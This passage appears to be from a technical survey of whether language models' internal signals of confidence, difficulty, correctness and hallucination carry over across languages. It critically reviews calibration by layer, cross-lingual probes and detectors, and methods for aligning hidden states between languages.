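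On exam questions in 15 languages, Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error of .05 in English and .23 on average in the other languages. In English, calibration kept improving up to the final layer. In many other languages, it was best in the late-intermediate layers, from layer 24 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, and then got worse. The same pattern appeared in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

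They propose that late-intermediate layers still represent all languages in a common way, while the final layer is fitted to English output because developers fine-tune models like Llama mainly on English. The difference between English and the other languages fits this explanation, but the location of the layers counts against it. In the 70B model, the layers better calibrated than the final one for German, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian were all between 71 and 80. Wendler and colleagues found that the output language replaces English in the same range of layers in the 70B Llama 2. The models and tasks differ, but layers so close to the output are unlikely to be the most language-neutral.

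### Why a late layer can appear well calibrated

Part of the effect may come from the logit lens. In early layers it gives the answer's letter almost no probability, so the confidence is near zero. By the final layer, Aya's average confidence is 77%, although fewer than half of its answers are right. The average confidence must therefore pass the model's accuracy somewhere in between, and near that point the ECE can be low even if the confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

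The results on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, look very similar. Zhou and colleagues measured Llama's confidence as the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer, and identified the best-calibrated layer for each language.

| Language | Accuracy | Best layer | ECE at best layer | ECE at final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | .64 | 29 | .12 | .18 |
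| German | .55 | 29 | .10 | .26 |
| Spanish | .55 | 29 | .06 | .27 |
| Russian | .53 | 30 | .08 | .30 |
| Japanese | .45 | 28 | .06 | .37 |
| French | .41 | 27 | .05 | .43 |
| Thai | .41 | 27 | .09 | .43 |
| Bengali | .18 | 23 | .02 | .66 |

Except in Russian, the best layer comes earlier in languages with lower accuracy. We would expect this if confidence simply grows with depth, because it would then match a low accuracy at an earlier layer than a high one. The most impressive improvement, in Bengali, is also the easiest to get without any information about individual answers, for instance by giving every answer a confidence of .18.

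Some of the ECE values also conflict with the other reported figures. If bins are weighted by size, the ECE must be at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and at most the average distance between each confidence and its outcome. For Aya on the exam questions, the difference is about .28, but the reported ECE is .24. For Llama in Chinese, the average distance works out to .36, but the reported ECE is .42. Unless the confidences come from different runs, the calculation seems to have weighted the bins differently, perhaps equally, which would let a few unusual answers have a large effect. AUROC is the safer guide here because it needs no bins.

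### Gains from using earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues turned their finding into three methods. The simplest takes the confidence from the single layer with the lowest average ECE on a separate set of labelled questions. The "good layers" method averages the probabilities from all layers that are better calibrated than the final one. LACE, short for Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble, makes this selection separately for each language k:

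G(k) = { l : ECEₗ(k) < ECE_L(k) }

c(k) = average of cₗ over the layers in G(k)

The table shows the results on new exam questions, averaged over the 15 languages.

| | Llama 8B: ECE | AUROC | Aya 8B: ECE | AUROC | Llama 70B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | .22 | .64 | .24 | .68 | .24 | .65 |
| Best single layer | .14 | .71 | .18 | .67 | .16 | .85 |
| Good layers | .12 | .74 | .13 | .69 | .14 | .79 |
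| LACE | .06 | .73 | .11 | .68 | .06 | .79 |

Only calibration improves in Aya, which could happen simply because an earlier layer has a more suitable level of confidence. In the two Llama models, AUROC also rises, from .65 to .85 in the larger one, so their earlier layers contain information about correctness that the final letter probability obscures.

The transferable signal may be partly obscured by the model's doubt about the form of its answer, which has little to do with language-neutral representations. Llama's average confidence in its Japanese answers is 24%. If the probabilities of the four answer letters added up to 1, the most likely letter would always have at least 25%, so the model must give some probability to other tokens. This may explain some of its low confidence. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four would remove this effect and show how much of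 the earlier layers' advantage remains.

The lowest errors came from adding isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to the actual share of correct answers. With it, LACE reached an ECE of about .03 in all three models, while the final layer had an ECE of .20 for Llama 8B and .09 for Aya. But LACE used a separate curve for each language, and the final layer used one curve for all of them. Since Llama's errors differ a lot between languages, separate curves would probably have helped the final layer too.

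LACE is also not zero-shot, because it needs labelled questions in every language. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 per language. Using 500 led to almost the same selection of layers, but when they used 100, only about half of the layers in either that selection or the original one were in both. On MKQA's open-ended questions, which Kyriakou and colleagues also used, the gains were small. The average ECE outside English fell from .26 at the final layer to .24 with one fixed earlier layer and .21 with LACE, but LACE made the English ECE slightly worse.

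### Probes for difficulty in 21 languages

Civelli and colleagues did train a separate probe on every layer, but to predict how hard a problem is for people. They built on *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, which examines English only. In that paper, the best probe predictions for American mathematics competition problems had a Spearman correlation of .88 with difficulty based on human success rates. For school maths problems rated by how often language models solve them, the best correlation was .58. That paper concludes that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for other models, but the two sets differ in both their problems and their labels, so either difference could explain the gap.

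For the multilingual study, Civelli and colleagues had GPT-5.1 translate 3,975 of the competition problems into 20 languages. They took the hidden state of the last prompt token at each layer and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (dᵢ − v·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖v‖²

where dᵢ is the difficulty of problem i, between 0 and 1. They trained each probe on one language and tested it on all 21. Every translation of a problem went into the same part of the data, so no test problem was a translation of a training problem.

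The table shows the average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual difficulty at the best layer, with that layer's average position in brackets. In the last two columns, "transfer loss" is the loss in other languages when probes use the layer that is best for their own language, and "own-language loss" is the loss in their own language when they use the layer that is best for transfer.

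| Model | Own language | Other languages | Transfer loss | Own-language loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | .816 (30.1) | .775 (15.7) | .190 | .020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | .799 (24.1) | .761 (9.2) | .226 | .015 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | .792 (14.2) | .753 (6.5) | .069 | .009 |
| Qwen3 8B (36 layers) | .855 (19.9) | .794 (13.0) | .051 | .024 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe near layer 16 predicts difficulty almost as well in another language (correlation .775) as in the language it was trained on (.796). Near layer 30, the correlation is only .585 in another language, compared with .816 in the training language. Difficulty can still be read from the later layer in every language, but no longer along the same direction. A difference between language means can't explain the drop, because it would leave the ranking of predictions unchanged. Either the direction for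 difficulty differs between languages, or the late probes rely on features that predict difficulty only in their own language. Civelli and colleagues favour the explanation that deep layers refine a shared signal in a language-specific way.

The exact position of the own-language peak means little, since moving from layer 30 to layer 16 lowers performance by only .02. The English study found a middle peak in one 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama, at layer 38 of 80, but peaks at layers 61 and 74 in two Qwen models of similar size. In Qwen3 8B, the own-language peak is near the middle, at layer 20 of 36, so the transfer loss is small because the probe never moves to the final layers. Civelli and colleagues report that transfer in Qwen3 still declines sharply in later layers. They also describe its two peaks as further apart than Llama's, but in their own figures the peaks are 7 layers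 apart, compared with 14 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Transfer was about equally good across language pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best correlations had a standard deviation of only .021 over the 420 pairs of different languages. These pairs include Swahili and Telugu, so the result is encouraging for languages with so little training text, none of which *Shared Doubt* covers.

A probe needs more information to predict correctness than to predict difficulty, however. A competition problem has one difficulty score, which is the same for every translation and every model, so a probe that recognises the mathematical content can predict it in all 21 languages. Whether an answer is correct can change with the language. Qwen3 answers 26% of MKQA questions correctly in English and 12% in Japanese, so at least 14 questions in 100 have different labels in the two languages, and a probe that only recognises the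 question can't predict both labels.

Civelli and colleagues checked whether the probes were only detecting long or formula-heavy problems. The best single cue, the number of formatting commands for formulas, had an average correlation of .32 with difficulty, far below that of the probes. They tested each cue separately, so a combination of cues, or the topic of the problem, might explain more.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* also tested whether the difficulty direction affects behaviour. Moving the hidden states of a small Qwen maths model towards "easy" raised its accuracy on another set of problems and made it write shorter answers with more code. In one example, the unaltered model repeated a meaningless word until it reached the length limit, while the altered model solved the problem. Some of the gain may come from preventing such breakdowns. Neither study tested a direction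 from one language on a model working in another.

### How the findings fit together

The layers that Civelli and colleagues call "shallow" lie between a third and a half of the way through the model, and most other researchers would call them middle layers. This agrees with the ablations in *Shared Doubt*, by Kyriakou and colleagues. Both studies also suggest that late layers harm transfer. In *Shared Doubt*, removing those layers sometimes improved scores in new languages.

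The two studies agree less closely than they seem to, because they used different tokens. Civelli and colleagues used the last prompt token, before the model answers. At that point, the correctness probe's weights were nearly equal across layers, and they became clearly larger for the middle layers only after the answer.

Zhou and colleagues' results point to later layers because of how they measure confidence. A probe can use any direction in the hidden state, including those that have no effect on the next word, but the logit lens can detect confidence only once the model has begun to turn its answer into a letter. That confidence is well calibrated only when the letter's probability reaches about the right level, so a middle layer could contain an excellent correctness signal and still do badly on this test. The signal could also transfer perfectly between languages without their experiments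 detecting it, since they did not train anything in one language and test it in another.

The missing experiment is to train a separate correctness probe on each layer in one language and test it in the others. If correctness behaves like difficulty, the transferred probe should perform almost as well as the oracle probe in the middle layers and much worse in the late ones. Qwen3's Japanese answers on MKQA would be the most informative case, because the French probe missed most of the signal in them. A probe limited to the middle layers would show whether the late layers caused that failure.

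## When does transfer between languages fail?

A hallucination detector is a classifier that flags a model's false answers, often from the same internal states that correctness probes use. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, trained such detectors on English answers and found that they did little better than chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, although detectors trained in those languages worked well. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer between English and Arabic in six models, and the results ranged from no loss to complete failure. Both studies limit the claim that the correctness signal is language-agnostic, but much of the failure seems to come from the detectors' inputs.

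### Detection declines less than accuracy

Datta and colleagues asked four Llama and Mistral models (7 to 70 billion parameters) for the capital of a place, the country it is in or its official language. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate about 2,500 questions of each kind from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They also used multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, which has no Urdu version.

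Their detectors take values from the final layer when the model produces the first token of its answer and pass them to a small neural network. The table gives averages over the four models for questions about capitals. The first row shows the share of questions the models answered correctly. The other rows show the AUROC of detectors that use the output of the final layer's attention component, which draws in information from earlier tokens.

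| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | .77 | .64 | .32 | .28 | .26 |
| Detector trained on the test language | .80 | .74 | .70 | .71 | .70 |
| Detector trained on English | .80 | .62 | .54 | .56 | .52 |
| Detector trained on all five languages | .78 | .72 | .68 | .71 | .67 |

The paper's main result, in the first two rows, is that a detector trained on Urdu still reaches .70, although the models answer only a third as many questions correctly in Urdu as in English. The models evidently contain information about their errors even in languages they handle badly.

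The contrast between accuracy and the detector's AUROC is smaller than it looks, because an AUROC of .5 is already chance. The detector's margin over chance shrinks from .30 in English to .20 in Urdu, a loss of one third, while accuracy falls by two thirds. On the Global-MMLU humanities questions, the contrast disappears, and both measures lose more than half of their margin over chance between English and Bengali. Accuracy falls from .66 to .42, where guessing would give .25, and the detector's AUROC falls from .76 to .62.

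Datta and colleagues summarise the contrast with a new measure:

TPHR(L) = log₁₀ ( |accuracy(English) − accuracy(L)| / |AUROC(English) − AUROC(L)| )

A value of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. The measure is unstable when the two AUROCs are close. For example, the value is 1.66 for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on the country questions in Bengali, because accuracy differs by 46 points and AUROC by one. But AUROC varied by more than one point between random splits of the same data, so the ratio of these differences could easily have been half as large or several times larger.

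They attribute the contrast to the detector choosing between two options while the model chooses among thousands of tokens, many of them rare in its training text. As evidence, they show that the models' predictions become more spread out in languages with little training text, while the detectors' predictions do not. But a detector can be equally decisive in every language and still be wrong more often in some, so this finding doesn't explain why the detectors' accuracy holds up.

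### English-trained detectors in four other languages

In the zero-shot test (third row of the table), the detector trained on English has an AUROC .12 lower in German and .15 to .18 lower in the other three languages than a detector trained on the test language. The losses are mostly larger on the other two kinds of factual question. On questions about official languages asked in Urdu, AUROC drops from .86 to .52.

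Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical internal value that averages 5 for correct answers and −5 for false ones in English, but −10 for correct answers and 10 for false ones in Urdu. The value separates correct from false answers perfectly within each language, yet a detector trained on English gets nearly every Urdu answer wrong. Such a reversal would produce an AUROC near 0, but the measured values are mostly just above .5. On the capitals questions, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and new language lie between .51 and .67, and the other is below chance at .41. This looks more like the quarter turn in the earlier French and Japanese example, where the feature lies along unrelated directions in the two languages.

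Wrong labels explain part of the gap. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the exact text of the reference answer. When they checked 50 answers about capitals in each language, this rule agreed with a human in 90% of English cases but only 80 to 82% in the other languages, mostly because it rejected correct names that were spelled differently. Unlike a detector trained on English, one trained on Hindi can learn which names the rule tends to reject. But the English detector's losses are even larger on the country questions, from .18 in Hindi to .26 in German, although the rule was right at least 90% of the time there.

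The final layer is a more likely cause. Civelli and colleagues found that late-layer probes for difficulty did well in the language they were trained on and badly in others. Datta and colleagues chose the final layer because earlier research had found no gain from other layers, but a layer that works well enough within one language can still be a poor choice for transfer. When the model is about to write the first token of a name, in Latin, Devanagari, Bengali or Perso-Arabic script, its final layer has to represent that particular token. A detector could learn that certain first tokens tend to begin correct answers, and this would not help it in another script.

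The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. On these questions, the first token of the answer is a letter from A to D in every language, and the English detector scores only .02 to .07 lower than detectors trained on German, Hindi or Bengali. The same-language detectors are weaker here, which leaves less room for a gap, but the English detector also keeps a much larger share of their advantage over chance. In Bengali, it keeps more than four fifths of that advantage on both sets of multiple-choice questions, but less than a third on capitals.

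Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment with values averaged over up to ten answer tokens. Transfer was still poor, so the choice of token can't be the only problem. The choice of layer could still explain the result, because the averaged values also came from the final layer.

Where transfer is this poor, a method without any training is the better choice. One of the alternatives in the study, semantic entropy, samples 20 answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and computes

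H = −Σ P(Cₖ) log P(Cₖ)

where P(Cₖ) is the probability of group k. A model that keeps giving the same answer has an entropy near 0. On capitals, semantic entropy had an AUROC of .64 in German, .59 in Hindi, .61 in Bengali and .59 in Urdu, better than the English-trained detector in all four. On the multiple-choice questions, the English-trained detector did better.

### What pooled training restores

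On capitals, training one detector on all five languages brings its AUROC back to within .03 of the same-language detectors, so a single detector can serve all five languages. Datta and colleagues conclude that transfer needs some labelled answers in the target language.

The detector's performance on the pooled data is weak evidence for a shared signal. The detector is a network with 256 hidden units, and the final layer makes it easy to tell which language the model is writing, so the detector could learn a separate rule for each of the five languages. A linear probe that did equally well on the same data would be better evidence, because it has only one direction for all the languages.

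The pooled detector also had far more training data than the others, including thousands of labelled answers in the test languages. The experiment doesn't show how few of those answers would be enough, or whether training on four languages would help with a fifth that isn't in the training data. If the extra languages kept the detector from relying on cues specific to English, it should do better on the fifth language than a detector trained only on English.

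### English and Arabic in six models

Alansari and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit common misconceptions. GPT-4o translated the questions into Arabic, and the researchers corrected the translations and removed those that no longer made sense, which left 772. Each model answered in both languages. GPT-4o then labelled every answer as hallucinated or not, and agreed with a bilingual annotator on 91% of a sample of 180.

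The labels differ slightly from correctness because a reply such as "I don't know" always counts as not hallucinated. Some of a detector's AUROC can therefore come from detecting replies that give no answer.

Two of the six models, ALLaM and SILMA, specialise in Arabic. ALLaM is a bilingual model from the Saudi data and AI authority, and SILMA is an adaptation of Google's Gemma 2. The table gives the AUROC of each model's detector, averaged over six training runs.

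| Model | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | .776 | .780 | .673 | .660 |
| Aya 23 8B | .760 | .734 | .829 | .573 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | .706 | .667 | .698 | .597 |
| Ministral 8B | .794 | .634 | .715 | .664 |
| ALLaM 7B | .647 | .507 | .699 | .573 |
| SILMA 9B | .789 | .433 | .700 | .439 |

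Alansari and colleagues write that transfer lowers performance in all models, but Phi-4-mini's performance rises by .004 from English to Arabic. That gain is meaningless, as are some of the smaller losses, because the test set has only 193 questions. Phi-4-mini hallucinated on about 148 of them in Arabic, which leaves about 45 other answers for comparison. With so few, an AUROC of .78 has a margin of error of roughly .07 either way. The paper reports the variation between training runs, which doesn't include this uncertainty.

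The failures of ALLaM and SILMA are too large to be sampling noise. The F1 score, another common measure of detectors, would have hidden them. It combines the share of hallucinations a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right. ALLaM's English-trained detector has an F1 of .81 on Arabic, below the .84 it would get by flagging every answer as a hallucination.

Alansari and colleagues attribute the differences to training data. They argue that models trained on a broad mix of languages represent English and Arabic more similarly than models tuned for Arabic do. As evidence, they present two-dimensional plots in which the two languages overlap more in Phi-4-mini and Aya than in ALLaM and SILMA. This explanation fits the results for transfer from English to Arabic but not from Arabic to English. Aya's detector loses .26 from Arabic to English, as much as SILMA's, but only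 .03 from English to Arabic. Overlap and linguistic distance are the same in both directions, so neither alone can explain that gap.

### Changes between layers instead of hidden states

The detectors in *CrossHallu* never receive the hidden states themselves. They receive measures of how much the states change from layer to layer, a method Alansari and colleagues took from an English-only detector called HalluShift. A softmax first turns the entries of each hidden state hₗ(t) into probabilities, pₗ(t). One measure then compares each token's probabilities with those two layers later and averages over the T tokens of the answer:

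(1/T) Σₜ cos( pₗ(t), pₗ₊₂(t) )

A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one layer's distribution into the next layer's. The researchers computed both measures for the model's attention patterns as well. They also summarised the token probabilities using, for example, the lowest confidence at any step of the answer and how abruptly confidence changes between steps. They then trained a small neural network to separate hallucinated answers from the rest.

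This makes the study an indirect test of whether languages share a correctness direction. If we shuffled the entries of all the Arabic hidden states in the same way at every layer, every cosine in the formula would stay the same, but a linear probe trained on English would fail on Arabic. These features could therefore transfer between two languages even if the model represents correctness along unrelated directions in each. They could also fail to transfer when the direction is shared, for example if the hidden states for Arabic answers change more in certain layers for reasons unrelated to correctness.

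When transfer between languages fails, the main problem must be a difference in how features relate to hallucination, not in their level or spread. Before testing a detector on a new language, Alansari and colleagues rescaled every feature to follow the same bell curve in each language, because Arabic token probabilities were generally lower than English ones. The rescaling uses test questions from the target language but not their labels, and it removes any constant shift in a single feature.

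Training detectors on one group of features at a time shows where transfer fails. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all six models and both languages.

| Features | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in hidden states | .70 | .56 |
| Changes in attention | .67 | .61 |
| Token probabilities | .64 | .58 |
| Attention and probabilities | .71 | .64 |
| All three | .73 | .61 |

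Hidden-state features are the best single feature group within a language but the worst across languages, where detectors do better without them. Alansari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these features are the most informative and transferable. Their appendix is more consistent with the results, as it describes hidden-state signals as more sensitive to a change of language.

SILMA accounts for much of the difference. Removing the hidden-state features raises its English-trained detector's score on Arabic from .433 to .753, only .04 below an Arabic-trained detector with the same features. With the hidden-state features alone, the English-trained detector scores .324, too far below .5 to be chance. In this model, changes between layers that accompany hallucinations in English accompany answers without hallucinations in Arabic, the kind of reversal Datta and colleagues imagined for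 Urdu. No combination of features gets ALLaM's English-trained detector above .57 on Arabic, so the choice of features doesn't explain its failure.

### High scores on translated answers

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports the highest scores outside English. Its detector summarizes the hidden states at 32 depths in the model, using statistics such as their length, spread and share of near-zero entries. A neural network combines these statistics with next-token probabilities, and an ensemble of six classifiers takes the network's output. The table gives the detector's AUROC on two sets of questions, HaluEval and TriviaQA.

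| Language | HaluEval, Mistral 7B | HaluEval, Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | .984 | .985 | .983 | .982 |
| French | .962 | .958 | .955 | .949 |
| Bangla (Bengali) | .891 | .884 | .876 | .863 |
| Amharic | .785 | .762 | .758 | .734 |

Alvi and colleagues describe this as cross-lingual generalisation without language-specific fine-tuning. The language models stayed unchanged, but the paper does not state which language the detector learned from for the French, Bangla and Amharic results. It describes the multilingual data as the union of all four languages and uses five-fold cross-validation throughout. If the folds mixed languages, the detector trained on labelled Amharic answers, and possibly on translations of the test questions. These results therefore cannot count as zero-shot transfer.

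Gemini 2.5 Flash translated each English question together with its answer, and the translation kept the English label. Mistral and Llama 2 were given these answers and did not generate their own. The detector therefore predicts whether a supplied answer is true, not whether the model's own answer is correct.

On TriviaQA, the true answers come from the dataset and the false ones from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A detector might separate them partly by style, for example if Gemma's answers are longer than the reference answers. Translation could easily preserve such a difference, and the detector would then work in every language without measuring truth. Testing the detector on true and false answers from the same source would show how much of its score depends on style.

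The decline from French to Amharic probably reflects how little Amharic the two models learned. It doesn't measure a loss in transfer, because there is no detector known to have been trained only on Amharic to compare against.

### Is the change of language to blame?

Whether transfer works depends on more than the language pair. Between English and German, the truth classifier of Bürger and colleagues lost a few percentage points of accuracy, while the detectors of Datta and colleagues lost .12 to .26 of AUROC on factual questions and .03 to .04 on multiple-choice ones. Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier on statements about several topics and the negations of those statements. Each detector that failed on factual questions was trained on a single kind of question, such as "What is the capital of X?".

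Narrow training can also cause failure within one language. In the English experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the directions learned from small datasets were mostly unrelated to one another. Datta and colleagues always tested a detector on the same kind of question it had learned from, so they can't tell a detector that works only in English from one that works only on the kind of question and in the language it was trained on.

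Alansari and colleagues varied the questions while keeping the language fixed. They trained detectors on HalluScore, a set of 827 Arabic questions written independently of TruthfulQA and partly about Arab culture and religion, then tested them on the Arabic TruthfulQA. ALLaM's detector scored .444, lower than the .507 it scored when trained on English. Because the detector also fails on new questions within Arabic, its failure between English and Arabic is weak evidence that the change of language is the cause.

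Averaged over the five models other than SILMA, changing the training language lowers a detector's score about as much as changing the dataset. Detectors score .74 on the Arabic TruthfulQA when trained on it, and .66 when trained on either its English version or HalluScore. In Ministral and SILMA, however, changing the language lowers the score much more. Ministral's detector scores .741 after training on other Arabic questions and .634 after training on the same questions in English. SILMA's detector scores .744 and .433, respectively.

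## Can aligning two languages' representations restore transfer?

If a probe fails in a new language because that language's hidden states lie in a different place, we could move them before applying the probe. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this in languages from English to Khmer and Lao. Mean shifting adds the same vector to every hidden state of the new language, while linear projection multiplies each hidden state by a matrix. Both made transferred probes more accurate, but they correct different faults, and a constant shift cannot explain the worst failures in the earlier experiments.

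### What a constant shift changes

If the target language's hidden states equal the source language's plus a constant vector d, all of a linear probe's scores change by v·d, as in the first example with French and Japanese. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and in the source language correct answers score +1 and wrong ones −1. If v·d is −3, correct answers in the target language score −2 and wrong ones −4.

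| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in correct answers | .73 | .12 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | .27 | .02 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy with the cut-off at 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Brier score | .07 | .39 |

Correct answers still rank above wrong ones, but the probe now classifies every answer as wrong. Subtracting d from the hidden states restores the source results exactly. Only the part of d along v affects the probe, so two languages' representations can be far apart without reducing its accuracy.

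The shift preserves the ranking only within one language. If we put the answers from both languages in one list, the AUROC falls to .75, because wrong source answers (−1) rank above correct target answers (−2). An application that ranks answers from several languages together therefore has to remove the shift, even if the probe ranks perfectly within each language.

### What lowers the AUROC

A fall in a linear probe's AUROC within one language needs another cause. Let t be the difference between the average hidden states of correct and wrong answers in the target language, and s the standard deviation of the scores within each group. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, express the separation of a linear score as v·t / s. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

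AUROC = Φ( v·t / (s√2) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The shift d does not appear in the formula. The table shows what happens to a probe with a separation of 2 in its source language, assuming that the hidden states vary equally in all directions around their group averages.

| Change in the target language | Transferred probe | Oracle probe |
|---|---|---|
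| Constant shift | .92 | .92 |
| t turned by 60 degrees | .76 | .92 |
| t half as long | .76 | .76 |
| t turned by 90 degrees | .50 | .92 |
| t reversed | .08 | .92 |

A transferred probe's AUROC can be low because the signal lies along a different direction in the new language or because the signal is weaker there. The oracle probe's AUROC distinguishes these cases. For Qwen3's Japanese answers on MKQA, Kyriakou and colleagues measured an AUROC of .64 for the French probe and .87 for the oracle. The signal is strong in Japanese, but the French probe uses the wrong direction, so mean shifting would not have raised its AUROC.

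The direction that separates true from false statements can change even within one language. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On the same statements with "not" added, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they worked only in later layers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), most pairs of truth probes for different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees), and probes transferred only between tasks where their directions were similar.

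The reasoning about constant shifts doesn't apply to Datta and colleagues' English-trained detectors, which did badly in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, because they were small neural networks instead of linear probes. A common kind of network unit outputs max(0, x), which is 0 for both −2 and −4, so a constant shift can erase differences between inputs and destroy the ranking. Mean shifting might therefore have recovered some of the lost performance.

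### Probes for false premises in eight languages

Xiao and colleagues wanted to know whether a model registers that a question lies beyond its knowledge. They trained linear classifiers on the hidden state of the question's last token, one for each layer and language, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built three datasets:

- FreshQAParallel has questions with true and false premises in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, and annotators rewrote it with OpenAI to make it true.
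- SeaRefuse has answerable questions and questions about people, places or works that don't exist, in five languages.
- TrueFalseMultiLang consists of Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, translated from English into seven languages.

None of these labels shows whether the model's own answer was correct. A model can answer a question correctly in one language and fail in another, even though the premise is false in both. On the false-premise questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 31% in English, 8% in Khmer and under 1% in Lao. A hint that the premise might be false raised these scores to 42%, 12% and 2%. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model makes too little use of what the probes detect. But the hint gives the model new information, and they did not report how often it would lead the model to reject a question whose premise is true.

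Without alignment, probes on the last token averaged 86.8% accuracy in their own language and 84.0% in others. Using an average over all tokens instead lowered accuracy in other languages to 79.5%. Transfer in Qwen2.5-7B was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Even at layer 19, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer. Khmer probes did about equally well in all languages.

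Some of the ten-point fall may be unrelated to transfer, since Khmer questions could be harder for any probe to classify. The 79% may also be close to a trivial baseline. The dataset has 1,200 questions in each language, made up of 600 originals and a rewritten partner for each. The main experiments seem to use only the originals, since each run trains on roughly 480 questions, which is 80% of 600. About a quarter of these, 147, seem to have false premises, since the scores on false-premise questions are all multiples of 1/147. A classifier that called every premise true would then be right 75.5% of the time.

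### Mean shifting

To apply a source-language probe to a target-language hidden state x, mean shifting first replaces it with

x′ = x + μ(source) − μ(target)

where each μ is the average hidden state of that language's training questions. Xiao and colleagues also estimated the averages from about 7,000 SeaRefuse questions per language, which were not translations of one another. The table shows accuracy on the premise questions for English, Thai and Chinese.

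| Method | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 53.1% | 66.3% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Means from about 480 translated questions | 75.6% | 78.9% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Means from about 7,000 unrelated questions | 72.0% | 77.9% | 86.0% | 86.6% |

Mean shifting therefore needs no parallel text, so it is easy to use for languages with few translations. However, it adds only about one percentage point or less in the layers where a probe is most useful. The large gains are in early layers, and the 75.6% at layer 4 is almost exactly the score of the classifier that labels every premise true. At that layer, the shift may have done little more than move most questions to the correct side of the cut-off.

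Xiao and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between languages' representations is a difference in their means, as Chang and colleagues found for XLM-R. The accuracy gains support this, but shifting all of a language's representations by a constant can't improve how a linear probe ranks the questions within that language.

### Linear projection

The second method looks for the matrix W that best turns the target language's hidden states into those of their translations:

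W = argmin ‖X_s − X_t W‖²

Each row of X_s is the hidden state of a source-language training question, and the matching row of X_t is the hidden state of its translation. The matrix W = X_t⁺ X_s projects target-language hidden states onto source-language ones, where X_t⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X_t, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. Averaged over all languages, probes were nearly as accurate on projected hidden states as when tested in the language they were trained on, and clearly more accurate than with mean shifting. Xiao and colleagues infer that the languages' representations also differ in orientation and in scale along each dimension.

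A line of algebra suggests a less interesting reason for this success. The source probe's score for a projected target state x, leaving out the constant b, is

(xW)·v = x·(X_t⁺ X_s v)

X_s v lists the source probe's scores on the training questions, and multiplying it by X_t⁺ gives the least-squares weights for predicting those scores from the target language's hidden states. Projection therefore amounts to training a new linear probe in the target language, with the source probe's scores as labels. Xiao and colleagues appear to have used the same questions to train the probe and to fit W. If so, the scores would largely reproduce the correct labels, and the new probe would be close to an oracle.

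Such a probe would do well even if the two languages represented false premises along perpendicular directions, so its accuracy doesn't show that they share a direction. It shows only that the target language's hidden states contain the information, which the language's own probes had already shown. The method saves labelling, but anyone with translations of labelled premise questions could copy the labels and train a probe in the target language directly.

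### Borrowed probes and "weak-to-strong" transfer

In Qwen2.5-14B, the highest accuracy in several languages came from another language's probe, applied after projection.

| Language | Borrowed probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | Chinese, layer 30 | 88.31% |
| Malay | Chinese, layer 30 | 88.64% |
| Khmer | Malay, layer 29 | 88.15% |
| Lao | Thai, layer 32 | 86.64% |

Xiao and colleagues see a pattern in which languages with more training text help those with less. But at each of the model's 48 layers, a language has one probe of its own and seven borrowed ones, so its best own-language probe is chosen from 48 and its best borrowed probe from 336. Even if both kinds were equally good, the highest score would probably come from a borrowed probe. At 88% accuracy, a test on 600 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points, so small leads are weak evidence of a real difference.

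A borrowed probe could still have an advantage. The Chinese probe's scores are graded, so they distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones, and a Thai probe fitted to them may learn more than it would from true and false labels. One could test this by choosing the layer and source language on one set of questions and comparing the probes on another.

The reverse pattern, which Xiao and colleagues call "weak-to-strong generalization", also appeared. After projection into Khmer's space, a Khmer probe was more accurate on other languages than on Khmer. They suggest that projection removes noise, since English hidden states contain many details that are irrelevant to the task. To test this, they measured effective dimensionality, the smallest number of directions that account for 95% of the variance. They also computed a participation ratio from the singular values σᵢ of the centred hidden states:

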